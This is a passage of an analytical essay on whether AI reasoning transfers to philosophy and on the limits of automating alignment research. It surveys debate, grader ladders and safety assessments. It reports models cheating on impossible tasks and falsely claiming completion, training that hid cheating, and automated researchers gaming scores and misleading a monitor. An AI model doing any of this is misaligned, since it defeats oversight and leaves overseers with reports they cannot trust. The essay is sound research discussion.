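Experiments on language models are a more direct test of transfer than the comparison with evolution. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained a mid-sized model on mathematics alone, using verifiable rewards. Its average score on four mathematics tests rose from 27.7% to 53.8%. Its average on four tests of skills that need little reasoning, such as following instructions and answering questions in conversation, rose from 45.7% to 53.2%.

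Huan and colleagues measured transfer by dividing the average relative gain on the other tests by the average relative gain in mathematics. The gains were about 52% and 176%, which gives a transfer of 29%. But most of that transfer comes from the conversation test, where the model's score rose from 10% to 28.2%, a relative gain of 182%. Without that test, transfer would be about 5%. Huan and colleagues scored every test for accuracy, so their results can't show what happens on questions without known answers.

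Yin, Fu and colleagues came closer to such questions in *Where and What to Reward?* (2026). They trained copies of a small model on 5,000 prompts each, varying the prompts and the source of the reward. For open-ended requests, an AI judge compared the trained model's answers with another model's, and the score is the percentage of comparisons the trained model won, adjusted for length.

| Training | Mathematics | Programming | Open-ended requests |
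|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics problems, marked with an answer key | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Mathematics problems, scored by a reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 |
| Open-ended requests, scored by a reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

Practice on mathematics with an answer key improved the open-ended score by 25.6 points, 45% of the improvement from direct practice. On a second test of open-ended requests, the share was 71%. A model that other researchers had trained on 46 times as many checkable questions, from many subjects, did not close the gap, scoring only 30.3. This is close to what the argument's fourth premise predicts.

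Still, the test scored answers by an AI judge's preferences, and the reward model had also learned from preferences, so direct practice had an advantage that may have little to do with better thinking. The untrained model had also never learned to hold a conversation, so some of the improvement from practice on mathematics may come from learning to finish an answer properly. Transfer to philosophical judgement could be larger or smaller than these figures suggest.

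Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, found that models trained to reason at length about mathematics were poor at conversation and creative writing. They trained their own models to reason in writing before answering ordinary requests, using a reward model to score the final answers. One of these models averaged 44.0 on three conversation tests, compared with 35.8 for a copy trained the same way but without the reasoning.

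Extended reasoning can therefore help with open-ended tasks when developers reward it on those tasks. That would fit the small effect extended reasoning had on models' ratings of philosophical critiques. But a model rewarded for pleasing answers may use its reasoning to plan how to please, and that would raise its scores on the conversation tests.

*Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) reports on a test closer to philosophy, of moral reasoning under uncertainty. In English, models fine-tuned on programming scored 25.5 percentage points higher than models fine-tuned on general helpful answers. The advantage did not extend to other languages, and in Hindi it reversed, mainly because the models differed in how well they kept to the language of the question. The English result is therefore weak evidence that training on programming improves moral reasoning, since a real improvement should carry over to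 other languages. The helpfulness training may also have caused part of the English gap by making those models worse.

Developers could instead turn open-ended tasks into multiple-choice questions, as *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (2025) does, so that a program can mark the model's choice. For the population question, the options might be two essays, and the model would earn a reward for picking the better one, but someone would first have to decide which essay was better.

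### Shulman's plan

Carl Shulman, who researches the effects of advanced AI, described another approach in an interview with the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Developers would write rules of good reasoning in ordinary language, such as "State your hypothesis before you look at the data" or "Ask whether you would accept this evidence if it favoured the other political side". A second AI system would check whether each answer followed the rules. Developers would test different sets of rules on questions with known answers, then apply the best set to questions without known answers.

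Shulman wants the set of rules to be small and simple, because a huge rule book could contain the answers to the test. He would also train a system to deceive people while obeying the rules, to test whether the rules allow deception. He has some evidence that a single rule can make a large difference. By his account, only about half of the results in prestigious journals hold up when other scientists repeat the study. Some journals now accept studies before anyone knows the results, and these studies hold up about as often as they should.

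In Bentham's Bulldog's version of the plan, developers train several superintelligent systems that reason differently. One might give intuitions a lot of weight, another might favour simple theories even when they fit the data less well, and a third might give more weight to judgements about cases than to general principles. The developers then put the philosophical questions to whichever system does best at mathematics, science and forecasting.

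An example shows how this could fail. Suppose two systems look for the simplest principles that fit the evidence, and both start from the principle that saving more lives is better. System A counts only measurements and calculations as evidence. System B also counts people's firm moral judgements about particular cases. Researchers give both systems 10,000 questions in mathematics, medicine and forecasting. Moral judgements don't bear on these questions, so the systems reason identically and get the same 9,400 right.

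The researchers then ask about the Push case, in which someone can save five people by shoving a hiker into the path of a boxcar. System A finds no evidence against its principle and recommends pushing. System B treats the common judgement that pushing is wrong as evidence against the principle, and recommends not pushing. The test results give no reason to prefer either system. Another million checkable questions would not help, because the systems differ only in how they treat a kind of evidence that never matters to such questions.

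A clear winner might be worse than a tie. Suppose System B's moral judgements bias its forecasts, so that it overestimates the chances of politicians it rates highly and gets only 9,100 questions right. The plan would then select System A. Ignoring moral judgements helps in predicting elections, but that is hardly a reason to ignore them in ethics.

Bentham's Bulldog recognises that good rules may not be enough in ethics without the right starting intuitions, but argues that training may improve the intuitions too, since a superintelligent system should not share common human biases, such as neglecting the size of a problem because it is hard to picture. However, people who prefer the trillion lives at a welfare of 2 often accuse their opponents of this bias, and their opponents deny it. Someone would have to take a side in that dispute before counting the system's different intuition as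 an improvement.

The plan is more promising for moral disputes that depend partly on facts. Shulman mentions people who argued that women should be kept out of certain professions because they did not want to enter them. If that had been true, nobody would have needed to keep them out. A system that had learned to notice bad reasoning on checkable subjects would probably notice this flaw too. It would probably also reject many arguments about population ethics that contradict themselves or misstate a theory.

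Shulman also proposes a harder test of the rules, which is to give a system only the information available in 1900 and see whether it can predict quantum mechanics. This task is more like philosophy than solving an integral is, because the system has to form a view without decisive evidence. But history provides few independent tests of this kind. Shulman points out that training a system on the right answer about quantum mechanics also gives it a hint about nuclear weapons.

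### Philosophers grade AIs, and AIs grade their successors

In Bentham's Bulldog's other training proposal, philosophers grade the work of AI systems, and developers adjust the systems to earn better grades. If philosophers can recognise work better than their own, one system should eventually surpass them. That system then grades the next generation, which grades the one after it, and so on. The graders judge the quality of the reasoning and try to ignore whether they agree with the conclusion, unless it is so clearly wrong that the reasoning must have failed somewhere.

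Small errors could accumulate along the ladder even if no single step looks alarming. Suppose each grader's marks correlate at 0.95 with the previous grader's, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and each grader's new errors are independent of earlier ones. After ten generations, the correlation with the philosophers' marks is 0.95^10, or about 0.60. After twenty, it is about 0.36.

The ladder is meant to produce some divergence, because a better judge should sometimes disagree with the philosophers. But a philosopher could not tell from the figure of 0.36 whether the graders' judgment had improved or worsened.

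Errors add up faster when they go in the same direction. If each generation overrates confident essays by 0.1 points more than the last, the bias reaches 1 point after ten generations. If each error were equally likely to go either way, the total would typically be about 0.3 points. Training makes errors in the same direction likely, because each generation is trained to score well with the grader before it and may pick up that grader's tendency to overrate confident essays. Philosophers could catch this early on by rechecking every generation, but their checks would become less reliable once they could no longer follow the arguments.

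Bentham's Bulldog suggests training several systems separately and trusting them on questions where they agree. Shulman makes a similar point about factual disputes, noting that scientists of many religions agree on when the dinosaurs lived even though their religions have incompatible creation stories.

Agreement between systems is stronger evidence when the systems are more independent. Suppose five systems answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 70% of the time, and neither answer seemed more likely beforehand. If their errors are independent and all five agree, they are about 99% likely to be right. If all five took their answer from the same source, the chance is 70%, the same as for one system. If there was a 50% chance beforehand that they had a common source, the figure is about 74%, so a reasonable suspicion of a common source removes nearly all the extra evidence.

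Bowkis and colleagues expect shared data and training methods to make the errors of AI systems more correlated than those of human researchers. The models' unanimous answer to Newcomb's problem may be an example. Developers could make agreement more informative by removing every discussion of the problem from one system's training text and checking whether it reached the same view. Disagreement is easier to interpret, because if two systems that earned equally good grades give opposite answers, the grading was not enough to lead both to the truth.

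### Debate and obfuscated arguments

Scalable oversight methods are meant to let weaker judges supervise stronger systems. In one such method, debate, two AI systems argue for different answers, a person or a weaker AI system decides which one wins, and developers reward the winner. They hope that false claims are easier to expose than to defend, so that telling the truth is the best way to win.

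Debaters can handle long arguments by breaking them into parts. One debater splits its claim into, say, ten smaller claims. The other picks the one it thinks is false, and the first splits that into ten more. After six rounds, the argument could contain a million small claims, but the judge has to check only one. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) models such debates mathematically. In its model, two debaters convince a much weaker judge that they have solved a problem correctly, even when the solution depends on human judgements.

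Debate fails if the honest debater can't find the false claim. Suppose a dishonest debater presents an argument with 100 steps, 99 true and one false, that all look equally plausible. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is wrong but still have only a one-in-a-hundred chance of picking the false step. If the honest debater picks a true step, the judge checks it and declares the dishonest debater the winner. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* states formally that a dishonest debater may quickly produce an argument that an honest one would need exponentially long to refute.

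Philosophers can struggle to find the flaw in an argument even when it is made in good faith. Many readers of Parfit's argument are sure that its conclusion is false, but they disagree about which step is wrong. If developers rewarded systems for winning debates, the systems could learn to write many more arguments like it.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes giving the debaters different jobs. The prover splits a question into smaller claims, and the estimator gives each claim a probability. The prover then chooses a claim and argues that its probability is too high or too low. If an argument has 100 steps and one is bad, the estimator can give each step a probability of 99% without having to find the bad one. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them are true is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the judge should not accept the conclusion.

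This method is useful only for stable arguments, roughly those whose conclusions don't change when the probabilities assigned to their steps change slightly. If an unstable argument is wrong, an honest estimator can still defeat it, but if it is right, a prover may be unable to win with it. Long philosophical arguments are probably often unstable. If 100 steps each have a 99% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is about 37%, but at 99.9% each it is about 90%. Few people could tell whether a philosophical premise deserved 99% or 99.9%.

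Debate has worked well in some experiments. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues had language models debate questions about long stories that the judges had not read. Human judges who followed the debates got 88% of the questions right, compared with 60% for people who answered without help. The debaters could quote from the story, and a program showed the judges which quotations were genuine.

Quoting Parfit can't settle which population is better in the way that a genuine quotation can settle a question about a story. The researchers also had an answer key, so they could measure how often debate led judges to the truth and could have changed the format if the results had been poor. With the population question, they could measure only how confident the judges became, which a skilled debater might increase on either side.

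According to Bowkis and colleagues, existing methods assume that someone can judge each small claim clearly and correctly. A debate about the population question might quickly come down to the claim that adding people with good lives never makes things worse. That claim is short and easy to understand, but philosophers disagree about it almost as much as about the original question. Splitting a question up is still useful if the parts are easier to judge than the whole. Some parts of philosophical work would be easier to judge, such as whether an essay describes a theory correctly.

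The judge also has to recombine the parts. Suppose a conclusion depends on two premises, each with a 70% chance of being true. The chance that both are true is 49% if they are independent, but 70% if they are either both true or both false. Bowkis and colleagues think current methods have no satisfactory way to handle such dependence between premises. It is probably common in ethics, since one bias could affect people's judgements about many cases.

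Dai has suggested a different way to deal with empty persuasion. Developers would train a copy of a model only to persuade, measure how this changed its weights, and make the opposite change to the original model. The idea is easy to try, but good arguments also persuade people, so the change might make the model worse at giving them.

### Learning from human philosophers

Developers could also train a system to imitate philosophers instead of having philosophers judge it. In *Three Approaches to “Friendliness”* (2013), Dai considered how the designers of a very powerful system could deal with unsolved philosophical problems. They could solve the problems themselves and program in the answers, but then they would have to foresee every problem the system might meet. The other two approaches leave the problems for the system to solve.

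In the black-box option, the system uses the minds of human philosophers to solve the problems, and the designers don't need to understand what philosophers do. The white-box option requires the designers to understand philosophy well enough to write it as an algorithm.

Dai objected that people have trouble testing and correcting a black box because they don't understand how it works. He added that the black-box designs he knew of would need superhuman abilities before they could solve any philosophical problems, so nobody could test them safely, and they might cause a disaster before they became good philosophers.

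One reader replied that designers could wait until they had simulations of human brains, then give the AI system the goal of finding out what a team of simulated philosophers would conclude. The team would consist of people, so designers could test it in the usual ways. Dai answered that cruder brain-inspired AI would probably arrive before accurate simulations, in which case the plan would come too late.

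Training a language model on philosophers' writing is a black-box approach, and it partly avoids Dai's worry about testing. Models were answering philosophical questions long before they had superhuman abilities, so people could examine the answers safely. But when a model makes a philosophical mistake, developers still can't identify which part of the method went wrong.

A white-box system would let developers increase its power gradually, check that its philosophy improved, and fix any faults along the way. Dai thought this might be the most promising option, though he had little hope for it.

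Imitation can also weaken a model's other skills. Huan and colleagues trained another copy of their model to imitate a stronger model's worked solutions, using only those that reached the right answer. Its mathematics average rose to 49.8%, not far below the 53.8% of the copy trained with rewards. But its average on the four tests that need little reasoning fell from 45.7% to 21.1%, while the reward-trained copy's average on them rose.

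Huan and colleagues found that imitation changed the model's internal workings and choice of words much more than practice with rewards did. If something similar happens in philosophy, training on excellent essays might teach a model to write such essays while making it worse at other things. Developers could reduce this risk by mixing in material on many other subjects. They can't easily switch to practice, because someone would again have to mark the answers.

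A model that imitated philosophers well would also reproduce their faults, such as letting the order in which they read two cases affect their judgments. It would have nothing to imitate on questions no philosopher has considered. Developers could ask philosophers to work on such questions and record their reasoning, but the philosophers would probably disagree on the hardest ones, and the developers would have to decide whom the model should copy.

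### Checking a substitute task

Developers who rely on transfer train a system on one task, which Bowkis and colleagues call the training proxy, in the hope of improving it at another, the true task. In philosophy, they might train a system on decision theory questions that have correct answers so that it improves at deciding which population is better.

A developer can measure improvement on the proxy precisely, but would have to judge answers to the population question to know whether the improvement carried over. A developer who could judge those answers reliably could train the system on the population question directly.

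Bowkis and colleagues see two ways around this difficulty. The first is to learn enough about how training generalises to predict what a proxy will teach, without measuring the result. Experiments like Yin and colleagues' are a start, but they can only measure transfer to tasks that can be scored. The second is to find better ways to judge the true task, for example through debate, if researchers can overcome its problems.

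Researchers can at least test their methods on tasks whose answers they know but the people or systems being tested do not. Bowkis and colleagues suggest tasks that experts can judge and other people can't. In philosophy, people with no training in logic could use AI debates to decide whether long arguments were valid, and logicians could then check their decisions. If debate didn't help even with these arguments, there would be little reason to rely on it for harder questions.

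They also suggest using research that people completed after a model's training data ends. In philosophy, for example, Edmund Gettier published a three-page paper in 1963 with cases much like the one about the stopped clock. The paper persuaded most philosophers that knowledge is more than justified true belief. Researchers could train models only on text from before 1963 and compare how often different training methods led them to find such a case. The models would have far less text to learn from than current models, but this would affect every method being compared.

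Such tests can only use questions that philosophers later came to agree on, and these may be easier than the questions still open or require a different kind of thinking. Finding a counterexample to a definition is a well-defined task, and people can quickly recognise a good counterexample. A training method might greatly improve a model's ability to find counterexamples without making it any better at deciding which step of Parfit's argument to reject.

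Bentham's Bulldog recommends using several methods and trusting the answers on which they agree. If the ladder and Shulman's plan led to the same view of the population question, their agreement would be better evidence than either result alone, because the methods have partly different weaknesses. But developers would probably start both from models trained on much the same text, so a mistake common in that text could survive both methods.

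## What the lag would mean for automating alignment research

A leading proposal for making very powerful AI safe is to have AI systems do more and more of the alignment research. This would be much harder if AI lags at questions whose answers nobody can grade, because alignment research contains many such questions.

Suppose researchers train a model to lie less, and the share of lies on their tests falls from 30% to 3%. The model may have become more honest, or it may have learned to notice when someone is testing it. Further experiments can help decide between these explanations. But the researchers also want to know whether the same training will keep a far more capable model honest, and the only direct test is to use that model where its lies could do great harm. They can't prove it mathematically either, because nobody has axioms from which honest behaviour follows. They have to judge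 how strong the 3% result is as evidence. Unlike some philosophical questions, this one certainly has a true answer, but nobody can check it before relying on the model.

### Empirical and conceptual alignment research

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith sorts research by how people can check it. He calls research conceptual if people can evaluate it only by thinking and arguing about it, as with philosophy and forecasts of the distant future. Einstein's work on relativity doesn't count, although it took a great deal of conceptual thinking, because physicists could check his mathematics and test his predictions.

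Much alignment research is empirical. In a 2025 study that Carlsmith uses as an example, Baker and colleagues trained a model not to reveal bad intentions in its written reasoning. The training hid the model's cheating but did not stop it. Another team can repeat the training and count how often the model cheats.

His examples of conceptual alignment research include a 2019 analysis by Hubinger and colleagues of the risk that training might produce a system with goals different from the ones its developers rewarded. Researchers at the time had to judge the analysis mostly by argument. As models improved, they could test some ideas of this sort, so a question can move from conceptual to empirical. Safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, remain partly conceptual because someone has to combine many different experiments into one estimate of risk.

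Carlsmith thinks people have a much weaker record of evaluating conceptual research than science. But he doesn't claim to know that conceptual research will be harder to automate. Like Bentham's Bulldog, he already rated leading models above most undergraduates at philosophy. Criticising an argument also doesn't require waiting for a laboratory result.

### Automating the empirical part first

Carlsmith's goal is an AI system that safely does every part of alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He would start with the empirical part. Researchers can see inside a model far better than neuroscientists can see inside a brain, and they can run experiments at computer speed. Once AI systems could do empirical research, they could do an enormous amount of it, and Carlsmith would use much of that research to find better ways of training and judging AI systems on conceptual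 questions.

Automated researchers could insert subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and test whether scalable oversight helps those people spot them. They could also study how skill carries over from easy questions to hard ones. If people can mark physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3, researchers can train a model on level 1 and measure how well it does on level 2. The result gives some indication of how well training on levels 1 and 2 would carry over to level 3.

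These experiments would be useful, but each requires a further judgement. A mistake somebody knew how to insert may be easier to find than one nobody has noticed. Level 3 may also differ from level 2 in a way that level 2 did not differ from level 1, and nobody could check this directly without marking level 3.

The plan could also be circular, if building a system that does conceptual alignment research takes a lot of conceptual alignment research. Carlsmith replies that people could build an AI system that does physics without doing much physics themselves, and he is cautiously optimistic that they will not need major conceptual advances first. He grants that someone must judge whether the new system is safe to use, and that this judgement is partly conceptual. So people would have to get at least one hard conceptual question right before they could use the system to help with others.

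### Objections to Carlsmith's plan

One critic objected that ordinary science depends on conceptual work too. The critic had wanted to know how long certain neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals between nerve cells, take to be reabsorbed after their release. Some sources gave about 1 millisecond and others about 10. Someone who relied only on experiments would repeat both measurements, get the same two numbers and conclude that biology is messy. According to the critic, the shorter figure actually measured how long the chemical takes to drift out of the gap between two cells, which repeating the experiments would not have revealed.

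If the critic is right, rewarding an AI system for experimental success will not make it a good scientist unless conceptual skill happens to develop along the way. The critic also concluded, more hopefully, that the market will push developers to solve this problem, because companies that want AI to do biology will need it to be good at conceptual work.

Carlsmith agreed about the market pressure but did not count the example as conceptual research in his sense, because once someone suggests that the shorter figure measures drifting, biologists can probably find a way to test this.

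The critic replied that checking an AI system's suggestions does not reveal the ones it fails to make. If a researcher asks a model whether a paper is missing a key idea, the researcher can usually check any idea the model names, but has nothing to check if the model answers that the paper looks fine. The critic had already shown language models theories containing a basic confusion and sometimes got flattery instead of a correction.

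According to Carlsmith, developers face much the same problem when they want AI to suggest more efficient designs for AI models. He was looking for reasons alignment would be harder to automate than other research, assuming that the systems are not deliberately holding back. A general weakness of current training is not such a reason, because it would affect other research too. The critic largely agreed, but warned that if fixing the weakness requires very different methods, the resulting systems may surprise people in other ways.

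Researchers could measure part of the problem by collecting papers that missed an idea someone later supplied, and counting how often a model supplies it. A good score would be evidence that the model can catch omissions like those. It would be weaker evidence that the model can come up with ideas nobody has had yet, which a new safety case might depend on.

Market pressure probably helps most where a conceptual mistake eventually costs someone money. A drug company that misreads a measurement will eventually have a drug that doesn't work. But a developer who wrongly thinks today's safety tests apply to a much more capable system may lose nothing until that system causes a catastrophe. Carlsmith accepts that market pressure leaves the alignment questions closest to philosophy unsolved, and that companies may solve the others too late to help much.

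### Wrong assessments without any intent to deceive

In May 2026, Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute described how automated alignment research could go badly wrong even if no AI system was trying to sabotage it. They imagine a sequence of AI systems, each helping people study how to make its successor safe. The research leads to an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the successor is not scheming (working toward a hidden goal). If that probability is high enough, developers put the successor to work, and it helps assess the system after it.

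Bowkis and colleagues are more concerned about a safety assessment that looks excellent but is wrong than about the research failing to find a way of making the successor safe, since people would at least know about that failure. Deciding what an experiment implies about a future system is hard to supervise, so an AI system trained on people's ratings of such work would learn their mistakes.

Even work that looks checkable includes decisions of this kind. An AI system that searches a model for dangerous behaviour has to choose which behaviours to look for, what situations to create and how to describe what it finds. In most sciences, later experiments expose bad decisions. But developers who rely on a mistaken safety assessment may release a dangerous system before they discover the mistake.

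AI models already misreport their work. Bowkis and colleagues cite AI companies' tests using impossible programming tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. These lapses are easy to recognise because the testers knew the tasks were impossible. A reviewer who reads a mistaken interpretation of a real experiment doesn't know beforehand that it is wrong.

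### Why AI errors would be harder to catch

Human researchers also misinterpret experiments, and other people miss their mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons for expecting AI errors to be harder to catch:

- Developers train AI systems to produce work that human judges approve of, so the mistakes that remain are mostly ones those judges miss.
- AI systems make mistakes that people would not think to look for. A system might put a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which gives the test away to the model taking it.
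- AI researchers that share weights, training data and training methods tend to be wrong about the same things.
- AI systems can produce much more research than people can. An assessment may then draw on so many results that nobody can trace how they depend on one another, and reviewers will be under pressure to read quickly.
- Research on superintelligent systems may rely on concepts or arguments that people cannot follow at all.

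The point about approval has the best evidence, since models trained on human or rubric scores have sometimes scored higher while their answers got no better or got worse. The point about arguments nobody can follow is the most speculative, and it probably matters least at the start, when AI systems will mostly do the kinds of research that people already do. Strange mistakes may become less of a problem with experience, because a reviewer who has seen a file name reveal a test will look for others like it. But a model may also recognise a test from clues too subtle for any reviewer to notice.

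Errors could also spread. Researchers currently choose the measures that AI systems try to improve, but AI systems may later propose their own. A flaw in one of those measures would affect every later study that used it.

One reader thought Bowkis and colleagues overestimated how far AI-generated research would mislead people. On this view, people who know the research contains mistakes will give it less weight, so a million AI papers might change their minds only as much as a few thousand human ones. The main harm would then be wasted effort. This seems right if the mistakes are scattered at random through the papers. But people still have to decide how much less weight to give the papers, and the right amount depends on whether the papers share a mistake.

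### Ten papers with one assumption

Bowkis and colleagues imagine that an AI system has written ten papers, each with some evidence that its successor is not scheming. All ten rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave. If people treat the papers as independent evidence, the risk looks very low, but if the theory is wrong, all ten may be wrong.

Some invented numbers show how large the difference can be. Suppose people think, before reading the papers, that there is a 20% chance the successor is scheming. Each paper reports one test. A successor that is not scheming always passes. A scheming one passes half the time if the theory behind the test is right, and always if the theory is wrong, because the test then looks for the wrong signs. There is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong.

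A scheming successor therefore has a 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 55% chance of passing one test. If each paper relied on a different theory, and the theories were right or wrong independently, the successor's chance of passing all ten tests would be 0.55^10, or about 0.25%. If all ten papers relied on the same theory, the chance would be 0.9 × 0.5^10 + 0.1, or about 10%. The table shows how likely it is that the successor is scheming after it passes every test.

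| Number of papers | Each relies on a different theory | All rely on the same theory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 12% |
| 10 | 0.06% | 2.5% |
| 20 | 0.0002% | 2.4% |

Someone who mistakenly treated the ten papers as independent would report a risk of about 1 in 1,600, when the evidence supports about 1 in 40. This can happen even if every paper is right about its own uncertainty. Ten more papers would lower the mistaken estimate by a factor of about 400 but barely change the correct one. But if a single study reduced the chance that the theory is wrong from 10% to 1%, ten papers would be enough to lower the risk to about 0.3%. Better judgement about the theory would therefore help far more than additional papers, and it may be what AI systems are slowest to provide.

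In this example we know what the papers have in common. Real assessors can easily see that two papers use the same technique, but they may not notice an assumption that everyone in the field makes. A new ability can also undermine many papers at once. If a system learned to influence its own training, every result that assumed it couldn't would become doubtful.

Assessors could ask an AI system to pick the few most important papers. That would leave fewer connections to trace, but assessors would then depend on the system's judgement about what is important. Bowkis and colleagues also point to methods from forecasting and safety engineering, including diagrams that record how pieces of evidence depend on one another. Drawing such a diagram for the ten papers would expose the problem immediately, provided someone had recognised the theory as an assumption.

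### Ten failures that benchmarks can measure

A study from August 2026 is more encouraging about the alignment work that can be scored. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had copies of Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small language models. These included deception, revealing private information, and sycophancy, here meaning giving in to a user's mistaken belief.

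For each failure, four AI agents surveyed existing research. Five automated researchers then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, sharing their results. In each round, a researcher chose a method and wrote a short paper about it before seeing any results. A monitor, also running on Claude Opus 4.8, read the code and rejected it if it used test data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model. If the code passed, the researcher trained the small model for about 30 minutes and received a score.

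The score measured how much of the gap between the original model's result and a perfect one the method had closed. For example, raising a benchmark result from 60% to 90% closes three-quarters of the gap. Chen and colleagues took the geometric mean of the scores on three to five benchmarks for each failure, so a method scored zero overall if any one benchmark did not improve. They also rejected methods that significantly worsened the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

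Anthropic, whose fellowship programme produced the study, reports that the automated researchers closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For each of the ten failures, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the automated researchers had never seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger and to nearly all the tests with Petri, an auditing tool that puts a model through simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. The methods therefore did more than teach the models to pass particular benchmarks.

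Chen and colleagues also gave 28 human researchers, who had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years, up to eight hours each to propose methods. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the automated researchers took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead. But on three of the seven, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on the model's other abilities. On the other four, the automated researchers took 8.6 hours on average.

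On deception, the automated researchers closed an average of 85% of the gap across several runs, while six human researchers' methods closed an average of 20%. But the automated figure includes only the best method from each run, while the human figure averages over all six researchers. Anthropic reports that Claude's best method for deception did only 20% better than the best human one.

The comparison also favored the automated researchers, who could try repeatedly, while the human researchers submitted an idea without seeing how it scored. The winning automated method was the best of about 150, so some of its lead was probably luck. Chen and colleagues therefore take the result as a sign that AI systems can find promising methods for people to refine, rather than as a direct comparison with human researchers. The AI systems cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 an hour for the human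 researchers.

Starting an automated team with a human idea made no clear difference. This suggests the automated researchers needed little guidance once people had defined the problem and chosen the benchmarks. Their own ideas were mostly variations on published work. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a published technique.

In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix all ten failures in an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, taken before most of its alignment training. It closed 65% of the gap in about 60 hours, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8. This experiment is the closest in the study to the plan of having each system help align its successor, but it is weaker evidence than the main experiments because Petri produced both the score Sonnet 5 was trying to raise and the final result. Anthropic's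 own training also had many other aims that the comparison did not measure.

Chen and colleagues found that the automated researchers cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the automated researcher resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. In others it imitated the format of a benchmark or tried to mislead the monitor. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported as the best for a failure came from cheating. They caught the cheating partly by reading the models' written reasoning, where the plans were often explicit, and they warn that a system that tried harder to hide its cheating might succeed.

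### Which alignment work will speed up first

Chen and colleagues chose their task partly because of the warning from Bowkis and colleagues. In the first version of their study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, they wrote that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works. In the later version, they replaced this with a more modest statement about benchmarks and evaluations specified in advance. The change is sensible because language models grade some of the benchmarks, and people decided which behaviours to test and what would count as deception.

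They also say their results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. Some failures have no benchmark, either because they are new or because they were too minor in weaker models for anyone to measure. Others may appear only after a system has been working for days. An automated researcher that tries 150 methods at 30 minutes each could try far fewer if each test took a week.

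Together, the two papers suggest that AI will first speed up work on failures that people have already identified and can measure easily. Experiments that need some interpretation will probably come next. People will wait longest for reliable help in deciding which failures to look for, whether a benchmark measures the right thing, and how safe a system is given all the evidence.

If AI speeds up only the measurable part of alignment research, the rest limits the overall gain. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 80% of research time goes into measurable work and 20% into hard-to-measure judgements. If AI makes the measurable work 20 times faster, the research takes 0.2 + 0.8/20 = 24% as long as before. That is about four times faster, a very large gain, but judgement would take up more than 80% of the remaining time. Researchers in a hurry would be tempted to shorten that part or hand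 it to the same AI systems.

How much the lag matters depends on how fast AI capabilities advance in the meantime. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note by a member of the AI Security Institute's alignment team, compares the feedback available for each. A developer who wants an AI system to make money can let it trade with pretend money, then with real money, and then run a company. Each test is riskier than the last but gives more direct evidence of what the developer wants to know, and the developer can usually survive a failure. For alignment, the equivalent of the last test would be to release a superintelligent system and see whether it causes a catastrophe.

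Automated alignment research may therefore fall behind unless researchers find tests that are fairly safe but still quite informative about more capable systems. The ten benchmarked failures might provide such tests if each new system is only slightly more capable than the last, because researchers could keep checking whether their earlier fixes still worked. After a sudden jump in capability, they would have to rely on judgement about a system unlike any they had tested.

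## Relying on AI for decisions that turn on philosophy

Even if researchers learn to build AI systems that reliably do what people want, people may want the wrong things. Dai bases what he calls the argument from philosophical difficulty on this worry. He argues that a good long-term future requires right answers to many hard philosophical questions, such as which beings can suffer. Technology advances faster than philosophy, so people will probably be able to act on these questions before they can answer them. They won't be able to undo some of those actions, and an obedient AI system would help them carry out a mistaken plan as efficiently as a good one.

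A civilisation that could settle other star systems might fill them with trillions of people whose lives are barely worth living, or with far fewer people who flourish. If it chose wrongly and made the choice permanent, the result could be an existential catastrophe (the permanent loss of most of the future's potential value), even if every AI system had done as it was told. Dai worries that once people can lock in their values, many will do so to show loyalty to a religion or an ideology.

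The argument is weaker if a good future can tolerate disagreement. In its interview with Dai, Forethought asked whether people need to converge on philosophical answers or whether good institutions would be enough. People who disagree about what makes a life go well could live in separate communities, each with its own answer. That would not help with the question of which beings can suffer, because a community that wrongly believed its digital workers felt nothing would still be harming them.

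Dai doubts that there is time to find the answers. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, a thread of brief posts, he says that treating AI systems well may depend on understanding consciousness, and that defending people against manipulation by AI may require solving metaphilosophy. Judging by similar fields, such as the philosophy of mathematics, he thinks solving metaphilosophy could take several decades or more, so he favours a long pause in AI development. One critic thought that metaphilosophers needed a much narrower task than solving every problem, and feared that people would use their failure at an impossible task to justify a pause despite its serious downsides.

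### Decisions that may not wait

Suppose a government AI system is honest, follows its instructions and is better than people at everything anyone can check. It is negotiating with another country's system over mining rights worth $100 billion. The other system says that it has bound itself to reject any deal that gives it less than $80 billion, and that its offer expires in one minute.

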